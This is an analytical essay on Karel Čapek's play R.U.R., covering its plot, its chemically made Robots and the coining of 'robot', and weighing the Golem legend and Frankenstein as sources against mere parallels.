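# The Golem, Frankenstein and Karel Čapek's R.U.R.

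## What happens in R.U.R. and how its Robots are made

*R.U.R.* (1920, first staged 1921) is a science fiction play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek (1890–1938). The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that manufactures artificial workers on a remote island and ships them all over the world. The workers take over people's labour, then fight their wars, and finally exterminate them. The play gave English and many other languages the word "robot". By 1924, theatres in New York, London, Berlin, Vienna, Paris and Tokyo had staged it (Catalano, *I robot di Karel Čapek*, 2020).

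Stories about artificial people are much older than Čapek's 1920 play, and readers have compared it with several of them. Whether a comparison works depends on what happens in the play and what its Robots are made of, and the word's later fame has badly obscured the second point. Below, "Robot" means one of Čapek's artificial workers, and "robot" means any of the machines later given the name.

### The plot

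The play has an introductory scene and three acts. In the introductory scene Helena Glory, the twenty-one-year-old daughter of a prominent businessman, visits the factory and meets its director general, Harry Domin. She represents the League of Humanity, which has some two thousand members and wants to set the Robots free. She mistakes Domin's typist, the Robot Sulla, for a human. Domin offers to have Sulla cut open to prove she is a Robot, and Sulla does not object. Helena then mistakes Domin's human colleagues for Robots and appeals to them as victims of oppression. They are Fabry, the technical director; Gall, the physiologist; Hallemeier, who studies Robot behaviour; Busman, who runs the commercial side; and Alquist, the builder. Domin promises her that in ten years Robots will produce so much that everything will be free and nobody will need a job. Alquist wonders whether there was some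 dignity in getting tired. At the end of the scene Domin proposes marriage and Helena more or less accepts.

Act one begins ten years later. Workers have risen against the Robots and smashed them, the Robots have been given weapons to defend themselves and have killed many people, and governments have begun to use them as soldiers. Helena reads in a newspaper that Robot troops have massacred more than seven hundred thousand people in a Balkan war, and she points out that they were following a human commander's orders. The same paper reports another week without a human birth. Nobody in the play finds a medical cause. Alquist thinks women have stopped bearing children because a world without work no longer needs people. Gall admits that he does not understand it, but says it is as if making Robots were an offence against Nature. Helena, who is childless herself, responds by burning both copies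 of the manuscript in which old Rossum, the scientist behind the company, wrote down how to make the Robots' living matter.

She does not know that the managers were counting on that manuscript as their decisive advantage. Robots in Le Havre have formed a union and issued an appeal to all the Robots of the world. When the mail boat arrives on time, the managers believe the danger is over, but the boat is carrying bundles of leaflets with orders for Robots to kill every man and woman, spare the factories, railways and mines, and then return to work.

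In act two, the Robots besiege the humans in Helena's sitting room, and the humans spend much of the act arguing about who is to blame. Gall confesses that for three years he has secretly altered some of the Robots, mainly by making them more irritable. Helena says she begged him to do it because she hoped that Robots with a soul would not hate people. Busman dismisses the confession because Gall changed only a few hundred Robots, about one in a million. He blames the sheer number of Robots, which he attributes to customers who kept ordering more.

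Čapek leaves the dispute open. Stepney's centenary essay, *R.U.R. and the test of time*, combines the two explanations: a few altered Robots learned to hate, and the unaltered millions simply carried out their orders. Details in the play support this more than Busman's arithmetic suggests. Radius, who leads the attack on the house, has one of Gall's special brains and has already told Helena that he wants to be the master of people. When Helena asks Gall about his best Robot, he names Damon. Damon went to a firm in Le Havre, where the first union appears, and later heads the Robot government.

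Busman wants to trade the manuscript for safe passage off the island, but Helena has to admit that she has burned it. He goes out to buy off the Robots with half a billion in cash and is electrocuted by the garden fence, which his colleagues have electrified. The Robots break in and kill everyone except Alquist, who has spent years laying bricks to calm his nerves. Radius spares him because "he works with his hands like a robot".

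In act three the Robots own the world but are dying out. They last about twenty years at most, they cannot reproduce, and the machines now produce only lumps of bloody flesh. They order Alquist to rediscover the formula, but he is a builder, not a chemist, and he fails, even when Damon lies down on the dissecting table and tells him to cut. Then two more of Gall's Robots wander into the laboratory, Primus and a female Robot with Helena's name. They look at the sunrise, tease each other and laugh. Alquist says he will dissect Robot Helena, then Primus, and each time the other offers to take the victim's place. He sends them out together as Adam and Eve, and reads the creation of man and woman from Genesis.

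How this couple could have children is a mystery, as Stepney complains, and Čapek had no physiological answer. In a 1921 article that Catalano translates, he wrote that he did not much believe in Gall's experiments, and he attributed the survival of life to a miracle of the human will to live. The scene may also have been an afterthought, and comparisons that rely on the new Adam and Eve should allow for this. Holý (2018), in *Karel Čapek*, a commentary for Czech students, mentions an ending in which Busman offers the manuscript in return for the freedom of the last people, and describes the awakening love of the two Robots as something Čapek added.

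### Inside the factory

Domin tells Helena how the invention came about. Rossum, whose name plays on the Czech *rozum*, "reason", went to the island to study marine life and tried to synthesise protoplasm, the living substance of cells. In 1932 (twelve years in the future for the first readers) he discovered a material that behaved like living tissue although its chemistry was different. In his notes he described it as a second way of organising living matter, simpler, quicker and easier to mould than nature's. The first sample was a blob of jelly. From this material he tried to copy whole animals, organ by organ. An artificial dog took years to make, looked like a malformed deer and died within days. An artificial man took ten years and lived for three days. His nephew, who thought like an engineer, stopped trying to copy nature, reduced the human body to what work requires and began production.

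The factory makes a Robot's parts separately. It prepares the living material as a kind of dough, in mixers that each hold enough for a thousand Robots. Livers and brains come from vats, and bones from a separate bone factory. A spinning mill makes the nerve fibres and veins, and another mill makes intestines by the kilometre. Workers then put the parts together in an assembly room, each adding his own piece, much as in a car plant. The new Robots go to a drying room and then into storage, where, Domin says vaguely, something inside them still has to grow. They learn to speak, write and calculate. A Robot can repeat a twenty-volume encyclopedia word for word but never thinks of anything new.

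The nephew designed the Robots with no sense of taste, almost no sense of pain and no fear of death. Male and female Robots are indifferent to each other, and the company makes female ones only because customers expect typists and housemaids to be women. The staff call it "Robot cramp" when a Robot occasionally falls silent, grinds its teeth or smashes whatever it is holding. Domin considers this a production fault, and the Robot goes to the scrap heap. Helena says it is the soul. Gall is developing pain nerves so that Robots will stop damaging themselves.

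The chemistry also matters to the plot. Stepney asks why the Robots cannot work out how they are made from the captured factory, since they had been running it. David Wyllie's English translation of the play includes a brief explanation. A Robot's life depends on two ingredients, the "biogene" and the "omega enzyme". The factory needed only tiny quantities, which Gall made himself from time to time, always working from Rossum's manuscript. With Gall dead and the manuscript burned, the Robots can still run every machine in the plant, but they produce only lifeless meat.

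### Čapek's protest against the metal robot

On 9 June 1935, Čapek published a column in the Czech newspaper *Lidové noviny*, *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (English translation 1996). He was provoked by news of a Moscow film in which mechanical robots, driven by electromagnetic waves, trample the world. Catalano identifies the film as Aleksandr Andrievsky's *Gibel' sensatsii*, whose giant machines have the letters R.U.R. on their chests. Eric, a British exhibition robot of 1928, had worn the same letters.

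Čapek said he had made his Robots "by a chemical path", with the enzymes, hormones and vitamins of contemporary biochemistry in mind, and objected that they had nothing to do with sheet metal and cogwheels. He imagined a new organic substance in which life might have developed had it not taken another path from the beginning. Partly out of respect for life, he did not let his inventor create an ordinary living cell in a test tube. He considered the idea that love or rebellion could awaken in a machine either a gross overestimate of mechanics or an insult to life.

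Earlier evidence supports Čapek's account of his intentions, although he gave it fifteen years later and while annoyed, which is reason for some suspicion. Domin's speech about Rossum's jelly already describes the chemistry, and in the London *Saturday Review* in 1923 Čapek described Rossum's artificial man as chemical and biological, not mechanical. The first Prague production is also consistent with his account. According to Horáková (2006), in *85 let Čapkových Robotů a jejich proměn*, Josef Čapek, the playwright's brother, dressed the Robots in plain blue factory overalls, and only the actors' stiff faces and jerky movements marked them as inhuman. She dates the first tin robot on a stage to a Paris production of March 1924.

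The protest overstates the case in one respect, because the play also treats Robots as machines. Domin compares making a Robot to making a petrol engine and tells Helena that "you don't kill a machine". Horáková points to the play's phrase "living machine", which covers both the Robots' organic material and their industrial design and manufacture.

Čapek's Robots are made of a kind of flesh, and their material behaves like living tissue before anyone gives it a human shape. A reader who pictures them as metal will place them too close to the Golem, the clay figure of Jewish legend that holy letters bring to life, because clay and metal are both dead matter that somebody sets moving. The same reader will place them too far from the creature in Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), which has a body of flesh.

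### The word and the dates

Karel Čapek credited the word "robot" to his brother Josef, a painter. He told the story in *Lidové noviny* on 24 December 1933, and Blackbird's *Inventing Roboti* (2022) gives it in English. Čapek went to Josef with an idea for a play and said that he did not know what to call the artificial workers. *Laboři*, from the Latin for labour, seemed too literal. Josef, with a brush in his mouth, muttered that he should call them *Roboti*. The Czech noun *robota* means drudgery, and also the forced labour that serfs owed to their lord. The anecdote is polished, but Čapek had nothing to gain by crediting his brother, which makes that part more believable.

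Some reference works mistakenly trace the word "robot" to an earlier story by Josef, "Opilec" ("The Drunkard"), from a 1917 collection. Horáková and Zunt agree that Josef does not call the story's mechanical double a "robot". Horáková says he calls it a "mechanism", while Zunt, in *Who did actually invent the word "robot" and what does it mean?*, gives the term as "automat".

Holý writes that Čapek finished *R.U.R.* a month after his previous play premiered in March 1920, which means April 1920. The Prague publisher Aventinum brought it out in November, with a cover by Josef. The National Theatre in Prague planned to stage it by the end of the year but postponed it. According to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Robot Celebrates 100 Years*, an amateur company in the provincial town of Hradec Králové ignored the postponement and gave the first performance on 2 January 1921, directed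 by an inspector of the state railways. The National Theatre followed on 25 January. A book or film that appeared after April 1920 therefore cannot have influenced the play as Čapek first finished it, although it may well have influenced how audiences understood it the following January.

### Sources and parallels

A source is a work that an author drew on while writing, while a parallel is a likeness that may have arisen without any borrowing. Critics easily mistake parallels for sources because a strong likeness feels like evidence of borrowing. To show that a work was a source, a critic needs evidence that the author could have known it in time, and preferably also a statement from the author or a shared detail too specific to be chance. Even then, both works may have taken the detail from a third, which for stories about artificial people is often Genesis, a book Čapek's characters quote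 freely. Authors' statements need the same care. Čapek called his play a modern Golem, but he also said that he noticed the likeness only after finishing it. Three readings of *R.U.R.* have to be tested against these standards: that it is a modern Golem, that it descends from *Frankenstein*, and that it is new because its artificial people are factory goods.

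## The case for the Golem legend

Čapek compared his Robots to the Golem, and he lived in Prague, where the best-known version of the legend takes place. The play also clearly resembles the legend, in which an artificial man made to work obeys orders without thinking until one day it runs wild.

### The legend

Judah Loew ben Bezalel (died 1609), whom Jewish writers call the Maharal, was a rabbi and philosopher in Prague during the reign of Emperor Rudolf II. In the earliest known printed version of the story, he uses his knowledge of Kabbalah, the Jewish mystical tradition, to make a servant out of clay. The Golem comes to life when Loew puts the shem, a piece of paper with God's name on it, into its mouth. He has one paper for weekdays and another for the Sabbath, and he takes the paper out at night. One Friday evening he forgets, and when the congregation sings the psalm that begins the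 Sabbath, the Golem goes on a rampage and the whole synagogue sways. Loew stops the prayers and changes the paper, and the Golem calms down.

The 2011 blog post *The real new earliest known source in print for the Golem* summarises this version from a footnote in *Der jüdische Gil Blas*, a picaresque novel that Joseph Seligmann Kohn published anonymously in 1834. The blogger thinks the second paper was meant to let the Golem rest on the Sabbath, like everyone else.

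Later storytellers changed both the ending and the Golem's duties. Kohn's Golem survives its rampage, but in the version Holý gives, the Golem smashes everything around it and Loew has to destroy it. The remains supposedly lie in the attic of Prague's Old-New Synagogue. Builders renovated that attic in 1883 and found no trace of a Golem, as Leiman (2010) notes in *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature*.

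The early Golem was a household servant. Loew made it to fetch water and chop wood, according to Humanities' *Golem Revival* (2008). It became famous as the protector of the Jewish quarter largely because Yudel Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi, published a book of Golem stories in 1909 and passed them off as an old manuscript by Loew's son-in-law. Rosenberg's Golem fights the blood libel, the accusation that Jews murder Christians for ritual purposes, and Leiman points out that it never kills anyone.

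### How the Golem came to Prague

Scholars who write about *R.U.R.* disagree about the age of the Prague story. Holý says that the legend comes from Galicia and that storytellers placed it in Prague from the nineteenth century on. Murašov (2006), in *Die Entstehung des neuen Menschen aus dem Geiste der Automation*, dates the story about Loew to the seventeenth century. Historians of the legend support Holý's dating.

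A Golem story did circulate in the seventeenth century, but it was about a different rabbi. Gelbin (2021), in *The Golem*, traces it to a letter by the German poet Christoph Arnold, which the scholar Wagenseil published in 1674. In the letter, a Polish rabbi called Elias, probably Eliyahu of Chelm, has a Golem that does housework and grows a little every day. An amulet with the Hebrew word *emet*, "truth", animates it, and removing the first letter, which leaves *met*, "death", stops it. Elias waits until the Golem is so tall that he can hardly reach the amulet, and when he stops it, it falls and crushes him.

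Nobody in Loew's lifetime seems to have connected him with a Golem. Leiman finds no mention of one in Loew's own writings, on his gravestone, or in any Hebrew book of the sixteenth, seventeenth or eighteenth century. Silence proves little by itself, but two eighteenth-century writers had good reason to mention the story. In a 1780 sermon, the Prague-born rabbi Yedidiah Tiah Weil listed famous golems, including those of Avigdor Kara of Prague and Eliyahu of Chelm, but left out Loew. Saul Berlin, writing in 1784, knew other legends about Loew but used another rabbi's Golem as his example. Leiman suggests that people in Prague may have begun attributing Kara's Golem to Loew at about this time, when they had largely forgotten Kara and printers were reissuing Loew's books.

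In 2010, the earliest printed version Leiman could cite was from 1836. The blog post on Kohn's novel moved the date back to 1834, and *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose* (Dekel and Gurley, 2025) also traces the earliest known version to Kohn. Kohn wrote as if people in Prague already told the story, so it may be somewhat older than his book. But there is no evidence for Murašov's seventeenth-century date, and he may have merged Loew's Golem with Eliyahu's. Holý's "Galicia" is also imprecise, since the early versions point to Chelm, but he gives the right century for the Prague legend.

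The Prague Golem had therefore been in print for more than fifty years when Čapek was born in 1890. At least one author had already turned it into a machine. Gelbin reports that the physician Leopold Weisel, in an 1846 collection of Prague Jewish tales, described Loew as "a skilled mechanic who made himself an automaton".

### Čapek's remark of 1935

Čapek's comparison appeared in the *Prager Tagblatt*, a German-language newspaper in Prague, on 22 September 1935 according to Catalano, or 24 September according to Ambros in *Golemové, roboti a proměny autorství*. Čapek was talking about the play under its German title, *W.U.R.* The German version names the inventor Werstand, a respelling of *Verstand* ("understanding").

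Catalano prints the remark in Italian and Horáková prints it in Czech. In both, Čapek says that the play is really the Golem legend in modern form, and that this occurred to him only when the play was finished. He recalls his reaction: damn it, this is the Golem, "the Robot is the Golem, carried out in factory mass production".

Writers on the play often leave out the middle part of Čapek's remark, which makes him seem to be naming his source. In the full remark, he is describing a likeness that he noticed afterwards. Holý quotes only the first sentence, just after introducing the Golem as a figure that could have inspired Čapek. The Czech Center's student exhibit *Robots and Golems, Oh My* goes further and treats the words "Golem in modern form" as Čapek's confirmation that the legend influenced him.

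Gelbin quotes only the end, as "the Robot is the Golem made flesh by mass production". She takes this wording from Norma Comrada's article "Golem and Robot: A Search for Connections" (1995). Neither the Czech nor the Italian version mentions flesh, and the word makes the Golem sound more like Čapek's organic Robots than it is. Gelbin also quotes Čapek on industry escaping human control and attributes both quotations to "later interviews", but the second comes from his 1923 article in the London *Saturday Review*.

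That article weakens the case for the Golem, because in it Čapek named a different ancestor. He called the creation of a homunculus, the small artificial human of the alchemists, a medieval idea, and said that the present century had to industrialise creation. He made almost the same statement in 1935, but with the Golem instead of the homunculus. Catalano collects four more of Čapek's statements about the play and its Robots, published between 1921 and June 1935, and the Golem does not appear in any of them. Čapek may have chosen the Golem in September 1935 partly because his readers in Prague would recognise it. Four years earlier, the comedians Jiří Voskovec and Jan Werich had staged a successful comedy there called *Golem*.

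The remark still has some value as evidence. It shows that Čapek knew the legend and found the likeness striking, and by his own account he noticed it as soon as he had finished writing. Authors also borrow without realising it, especially from stories they have known for years. But unconscious borrowing is hard to prove from an author's statements. The case for it needs evidence in the play and a version of the legend that Čapek could have known before he wrote it.

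### Golem stories before April 1920

Such versions were easy to find. Holý mentions Alois Jirásek, who retold the legend in Czech, and Gustav Meyrink, whose German novel *The Golem* appeared in 1915. Meyrink's novel is more famous, but it is an unlikely model for a play about artificial workers. As the Jewish Museum Berlin explains, its Golem is a marginal figure, a ghostly creature that appears in the alleys of the Jewish quarter every thirty-three years. Meyrink does include a brief version of the old story. The blog essay *The Golem (1928) by Gustav Meyrink* quotes the passage, in which a rabbi makes an artificial man to help ring the bells.

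The Golem had also reached the stage and the cinema. Ambros identifies Arthur Holitscher's *Der Golem* (1908) as the first play on the subject. The actor Paul Wegener was supposed to play the title role, but he did not want to stand still and silent on stage for a whole act. The production fell through, and Wegener made a film instead. Holitscher sued him and lost, because no author holds the rights to a legend.

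Holý dates the first Golem film to 1914 and credits it to Henrik Galeen, while the Jewish Museum Berlin lists it under Wegener's name and dates it to 1915. Wegener made another in 1917. Čapek could have seen either, but Ambros says that no copies survive, so nobody can compare them with *R.U.R.* in detail. Wegener's third film, *The Golem: How He Came into the World*, is the one people still watch, but it opened in Berlin on 29 October 1920, about six months after Čapek finished his play, so it cannot be a source. Gelbin notes that Wegener's Golem in this film and Čapek's Robots both develop feelings and erotic desires, but given those dates, the likeness can only be a parallel.

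The Čapek brothers had written about artificial people before R.U.R., but this early work gives little support to the case for the Golem legend. Horáková lists several of these stories, and none is about a Golem. In one, "L'éventail", the eighteenth-century clockmaker Henri-Louis Jaquet-Droz appears with his mechanical figures.

### Testing the likenesses

Murašov compares the legend with the text of the play in detail. He assumes that the legend underlies *R.U.R.* and asks how Čapek transformed it. He is not always careful with the plot (he puts Alquist, the builder, in charge of Robot psychology), but several of his parallels are worth testing.

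The best argument for the Golem legend is that people make both the Golem and the Robots to work for them. Murašov describes the Golem as a fantasy of a labourer and fighter who is always available. The fighter is the weaker part of the parallel, because it depends on the protector Golem that Rosenberg popularised in 1909, but the labourer is as old as the legend's first printed versions. If the blogger is right about the Sabbath paper, Kohn's Golem even runs wild on the one evening when its master fails to give it a rest. The Robots' revolt is different, because they do not ask for rest. Radius wants to be the master of people, and the leaflets include an order for the Robots to go back to work once they have killed everyone.

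Murašov also compares the "colloidal jelly" that Rossum discovers with the Golem's clay. Both are soft and shapeless. Gelbin explains that "golem" comes from Psalm 139, where translators often render it as "shapeless mass" or "embryo". Those meanings fit the dough in the factory's mixers better than they fit a finished clay man. A Czech reader would not have found the word in the psalm, though, because the Kralice Bible, which Ambros quotes, translates it as *trupel*. Unlike Rossum's jelly, which is lifelike from the start, the clay is dead until someone adds the holy name.

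The parallel with the "working giants" is weaker. Before the factory settled on Robots of normal human size, young Rossum tried to build giants, and Murašov connects these with the huge, clumsy Golem. But Arnold's Golem is dangerous because it keeps growing, while the giants were a failed product that kept breaking. Moreover, the growing Golem belongs to the story about Eliyahu of Chelm, and Kohn's Golem shakes a synagogue without growing.

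Murašov calls the Robots sexless, like the Golem, but the factory makes male and female models, so "without desires" would be more accurate. Holý makes a better comparison when he says that neither the Golem nor the ordinary Robots think for themselves. But the traditional Golem cannot speak, whereas the Robots type letters and have memories so good that, according to Domin, they could teach at universities.

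Murašov is most interested in writing. In the legend, Hebrew letters create life, and only a learned man knows how to use them. In the play, the secret of the Robots' living matter exists only in Rossum's manuscript. Murašov even interprets Radius's early outburst in the library as an attack on written culture. That is a stretch, because Radius smashes statues and pictures rather than books.

Both stories involve a written secret, but the manuscript does not work like a shem. The shem keeps one Golem going from inside its body, and Loew can stop that Golem at once by taking the paper out. The manuscript is a set of instructions for making Robots. No Robot carries it, so the existing Robots keep functioning after Helena burns it. Burning it prevents anyone from making new ones but does not stop the revolt.

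Rossum's manuscript has a closer equivalent in the *Sefer Yetzirah*, the "Book of Creation", which Murašov describes as the starting point of the legend. A scholar could supposedly create life by combining the letters of the Hebrew alphabet according to this book. But the most important thing that happens to Rossum's manuscript is that it is burned, and Loew does not burn the book to get rid of his Golem.

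The Golem's rampage is also unlike the Robots' revolt. It begins because Loew forgets something, has no aim, and ends when he changes the paper, whereas the Robots form a union, print leaflets and follow a plan. A closer match is "Robot cramp", the unexplained fit of a single Robot, but Čapek could easily have had another model for that, or none. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. Jewish Review of Books' *Brave New Golems* finds little difference between golems and such brooms. The two traditions are also hard to separate. Gelbin writes that Jewish writers of the 1840s suggested that the Golem had inspired Goethe, and that later Golem stories borrowed from Goethe.

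Murašov himself points out that *R.U.R.* ends in the opposite way, with the creatures winning. Loew loses control of his Golem for part of an evening and then regains it. Arnold's older story is closer to *R.U.R.* because the maker dies, but he dies when the Golem he has just stopped falls on him. The Golem doesn't decide to kill its maker in either story.

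## The case for Frankenstein

Unlike the Golem, the creature in Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818) hates its maker and can explain why. Its maker brings it to life with science rather than holy letters. On both points the novel is closer to *R.U.R.* than the Golem legend is, and English-speaking critics have linked the novel and the play since the play reached New York.

Victor Frankenstein, a young student of chemistry and anatomy, spends nearly two years building an eight-foot man out of parts from dissecting rooms and slaughterhouses. When it opens its eyes, he is horrified and runs away. The creature learns to speak and read by secretly watching a family, but everyone who sees it attacks it or flees. It kills Victor's young brother, then finds Victor and asks him to make it a female companion. Victor agrees, but when she is almost finished he tears her to pieces, fearing that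 the pair will have children and start a race dangerous to humanity. In revenge, the creature kills Victor's best friend and his bride. Victor chases it into the Arctic and dies there, and the creature goes off to burn itself.

### What critics have claimed

In *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*, the technology analyst John M. Jordan calls the debt *R.U.R.* owes to *Frankenstein* "substantial". He argues that in both works people show hubris by trying to create life, a flawed relationship between creator and creature drives the plot, and the conflict ends in bloodshed.

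Reviewers made the comparison much earlier. The Theatre Guild opened *R.U.R.* in New York on 9 October 1922, and the next day the *New York Times* ran a review headlined "A Czecho-Slovak Frankenstein". Catalano quotes the phrase without naming the critic, but Higbie's *Why Do Robots Rebel?* (2012) identifies him as John Corbin. Another review used the phrase "Man-Made Monster". Broun's *In the New York Theaters* (1922) told Kansas City readers that Helena hopes for better feeling "between the men and the monsters". The Nevada State Journal's *Russians at Large* (1922), a column that mistook Čapek for a Russian, described an inventor who "goes into the Frankenstein business on a wholesale scale".

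In *The Rest of the Robots*, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov (1964) thought that Shelley and Čapek had both retold the story of Faust, the scholar who seeks forbidden knowledge and is ruined by it. He complained that later writers had copied them until robots in magazine stories did little except destroy their creators. The robots in his own stories are safe, but some people fear them anyway, and he called this fear a "Frankenstein complex". In another book, which Horáková summarises, he said that the plot of *R.U.R.* had strengthened this complex.

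Asimov was presenting his robots as the alternative, so it suited him to make earlier stories look alike. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots* traces the term "Frankenstein complex" to his story "Little Lost Robot" (1947) and finds little sign of the complex in the robot stories of about 1940, when he started writing his own. By then many fictional robots were sympathetic. Some older stories fit his description, such as Harl Vincent's "Rex" (1934), in which a robot takes over the world. But Asimov's charge is about the play's influence on later writers, and it could be true even if Čapek had never read Shelley's novel.

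### Old Rossum, Gall and Victor

Asimov compares Rossum with Frankenstein because both discover how to create artificial men, and Old Rossum does resemble Victor. Both work alone for years to make a complete human being. Asimov says that Victor brings his creature to life with electricity, but Shelley is vaguer. Victor mentions a "spark of being" and refuses to explain his method, so that nobody can repeat it. Old Rossum writes his method down, and the plot of R.U.R. depends on that one manuscript.

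The Spectator's *"R.U.R." at St. Martin's* (1923), a review of the London production, found this part of the plot ridiculous. The reviewer objected that a factory making Robots by the hundred thousand would have at least a hundred printed copies of the formula, and that nobody would write a tragedy about Henry Ford losing the formula for his cars. The criticism is reasonable, but it also helps the case for *Frankenstein*. A secret that depends on one man's notes suits a story about a lone inventor, and Čapek kept that plot device even though he had turned the invention into an industry.

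Old Rossum and Victor Frankenstein have different motives. Bolton (2024), in *Prove You're Not a Robot*, calls Old Rossum a mad scientist and quotes his wish to "scientifically dethrone God", a motive Čapek confirmed in 1923. Victor wants glory, hopes to defeat disease, and imagines a new species that will be grateful to him, but he is not trying to prove anything about God. Jordan's word "hubris" fits both men, but Bolton also applies it to young Rossum, the engineer who wants to improve on the human design, and to Domin, the company director who wants to return people to Paradise. Shelley's novel has no counterpart to either. In the English version that Blackbird's *R.U.R. Introduction* (2022) quotes, Alquist says the old man cared only about "his Godless tricks" and the young one about his fortune.

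A bigger problem is that nothing Old Rossum makes turns on him. His artificial man soon dies, and the Robots come from his nephew's factory. Asimov writes of the "ultimate fate of Frankenstein and Rossum" as if they had shared one, but the Robots kill the managers, not Old Rossum.

Dr. Gall is a better match for Victor. The *Spectator* reviewer thought Gall carried on the tradition of Old Rossum rather than the nephew's, because he keeps experimenting. Like Victor, he works in secret and confesses too late, and some of the Robots he altered lead the attack in which he dies. Broun ignores the dispute over what caused the revolt. In his summary, the scientist makes the Robots more like men, and they hate men more than ever.

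Gall and Victor make different mistakes, however. Victor creates a being with human feelings and abandons it, whereas Gall gives feelings to beings that have almost none, because Helena pities them.

### Radius and the creature

Radius is the best evidence that R.U.R. has a creature that hates its makers. Jordan quotes the scene in which Helena visits Radius after he has smashed the statues in the library. She asks why he hates people, and he answers that they are less skilful than Robots and only give orders.

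Shelley's creature has a different grievance. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," it tells Victor, and it promises to be good again if he makes it happy. Radius despises people and asks only for power. He has received the kindness that the creature never did. Helena placed him in the library to prove that Robots are people's equals, and she saves him from the stamping mill, where the factory destroys faulty Robots, but he still leads the revolt. Shelley's novel leaves open the possibility that sympathy would have prevented the murders, while in *R.U.R.* Helena's sympathy may have helped cause the killings.

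Their reading is a closer parallel. The creature hears a history of the world's empires read aloud and cannot understand how human beings can be both so noble and so vicious. It then finds books, including *Paradise Lost*, and compares itself with Adam and Satan. Radius has a whole library. In the 1923 English version, which Higbie quotes, he later tells Alquist that anyone who wants to be human must slaughter and dominate, and adds, "Read history." Both learn about human cruelty from books, although the creature is at first disgusted by it and Radius treats it as instruction. Neither Old Rossum nor the Golem offers anything similar. Still, a library is an obvious place to educate an artificial person, so Čapek could have thought of it without Shelley.

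Some of the resemblance between *R.U.R.* and *Frankenstein* may come from the English adaptation. Jordan quotes Radius's victory speech from the 1923 version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, in which Radius complains that "Mankind gave us too little life." The complaint sounds very much like Shelley's creature reproaching Victor. But it does not appear in Claudia Novack-Jones's 1990 translation, which Higbie quotes and where the speech ends with "The rule of Robots!" Bolton considers the 1990 version accurate and says that Selver and Playfair made drastic changes, including cutting the character Damon.

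### The refused mate and the Robot couple

Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over* compares the Robots' search for the lost formula with the creature's request for a mate. In both stories, artificial beings ask a human for something they cannot make themselves, the creature to have a companion and the Robots to save their kind from extinction. Victor could grant the request but changes his mind, whereas Alquist would help if he knew how.

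Victor destroys the female because he fears her descendants would threaten the human race. In *R.U.R.* the Robots have already killed everyone except Alquist without having any children, so he has nobody left to protect when he finds Primus and Robot Helena. He sends them out to begin the kind of new race that Victor was determined to prevent. According to the plot summary in the American edition of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the audience understands at this point that "mankind is about to start afresh". "Mankind" here includes the kind of children Victor thought of as devils.

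This could be a deliberate reply to Shelley, but there are simpler explanations. Higbie, drawing on biographies of Čapek, says the play originally ended with the Robots' triumph. Čapek told the actress Olga Scheinpflugová, whom he later married, that this ending had made him despair, and Higbie thinks he added the lovers partly to imagine a future with her. The names Adam and Eve come from Genesis, which also influenced Shelley's novel through *Paradise Lost*. Her creature tells Victor that it ought to have been his Adam. Since Shelley and Čapek both used the story of Adam, they could easily have arrived at an artificial couple independently.

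### Likeness without proof of borrowing

Čapek wrote his play a century after *Frankenstein* was published, so he could have borrowed from it. But Jordan argues only from shared themes. He does not show that Čapek had read the novel, say in which language he might have read it, or quote any remark by Čapek about Shelley. Hubris, a troubled relationship between maker and creature, and a violent ending are too common to prove borrowing. Asimov himself traced the theme of hubris back to Faust.

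Čapek himself said he had moved an older artificial being into a factory, and he named it as the homunculus or the Golem. The Nevada columnist had made the same point in 1922 using *Frankenstein*. All three comparisons describe the play about equally well, so it is hard to use any one of them as evidence of what Čapek had in mind.

Čapek could also have absorbed Shelley's idea indirectly. Tassanyi (2025), in *Robot jako cizinec*, a Czech dissertation on robots in science fiction, begins the robot's literary history with the monster of 1818 and its turn against its creator. Six further stages, dated between 1868 and 1909, come before *R.U.R.*, including a metal machine with a man's body, machines that might become conscious, and armies of robots in the hands of the powerful. This history supports a weaker but more believable claim than Jordan's, that Shelley helped to establish a kind of story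 that many writers had used by 1920. Čapek could have learned it from any of them, so the likeness Jordan has shown between the novel and the play does not establish that Čapek borrowed from Shelley.

### Monsters or mechanised people

Horáková's account of the play's reception suggests that the link with *Frankenstein* is largely an American addition. She argues that Americans placed the Robots in a line of artificial beings descended from Frankenstein's monster, while Europeans saw them as representing people whom modern life was turning into machines. She attributes this partly to the English version, which dropped the meaningful names of many characters, and to the New York production, which emphasised the adventure plot of humans against their creations. She adds that to English speakers "robot" may even have suggested "rob", and therefore an enemy. Catalano notes that the American posters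 presented the Robots as unpredictable monsters. He says Čapek insisted that the Robots were not the real protagonists and wanted audiences to notice the heroism of the last human survivors.

The American reviews were more varied than this contrast suggests. Corbin, whose first review had "Frankenstein" in its headline, returned to the play in the *New York Times* on 15 October 1922. According to Higbie, he wrote that civilisation's true enemy was "the mechanized human being". This is very close to the reading that Horáková considers European. The critic Robert Allerton Parker saw the Robots as a symbol of a growing part of the population under the discipline of machinery. The Theatre Guild's *Producer's Note* (1923) quotes a review in *The Call* that praised the play as a satire on "our mechanized civilization". Rosa Knuuti, writing for the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical American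 union, warned that capitalism was trying to turn workers into robots.

Horáková is probably right about the production and the general direction of American taste, but the same American critic could see both a monster and a mechanised worker. Audiences' reactions in 1922 show how easily the play fitted a story they already knew, but not what Čapek had read by April 1920.

According to Horáková's summary, even Asimov, who disliked that story, recognised that Čapek had extended the Frankenstein complex from what was usually a private quarrel between a master and an artificial servant to the whole of society. *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility*, in The New Atlantis, likewise contrasts the small-scale harm done by Frankenstein's monster with the global destruction in *R.U.R.* The motives also differ. Shelley's creature strangles three people dear to Victor because it wants him to suffer.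 The Robots set out to kill everyone, and most of their victims had no part in making Robots.

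## The case that the factory makes R.U.R. a new kind of story

Rabbi Loew makes one Golem and Victor Frankenstein finishes one creature, but Rossum's factory distributes fifteen thousand Robots a day. Catalano considers this the play's break with tradition, because the Golem, the monster and the homunculus were individuals, while Čapek's artificial being is produced in series. Horáková agrees, describing the Robot as an industrially produced image of man that loses its uniqueness because there are so many copies. She adds that people of the period felt they were losing their own.

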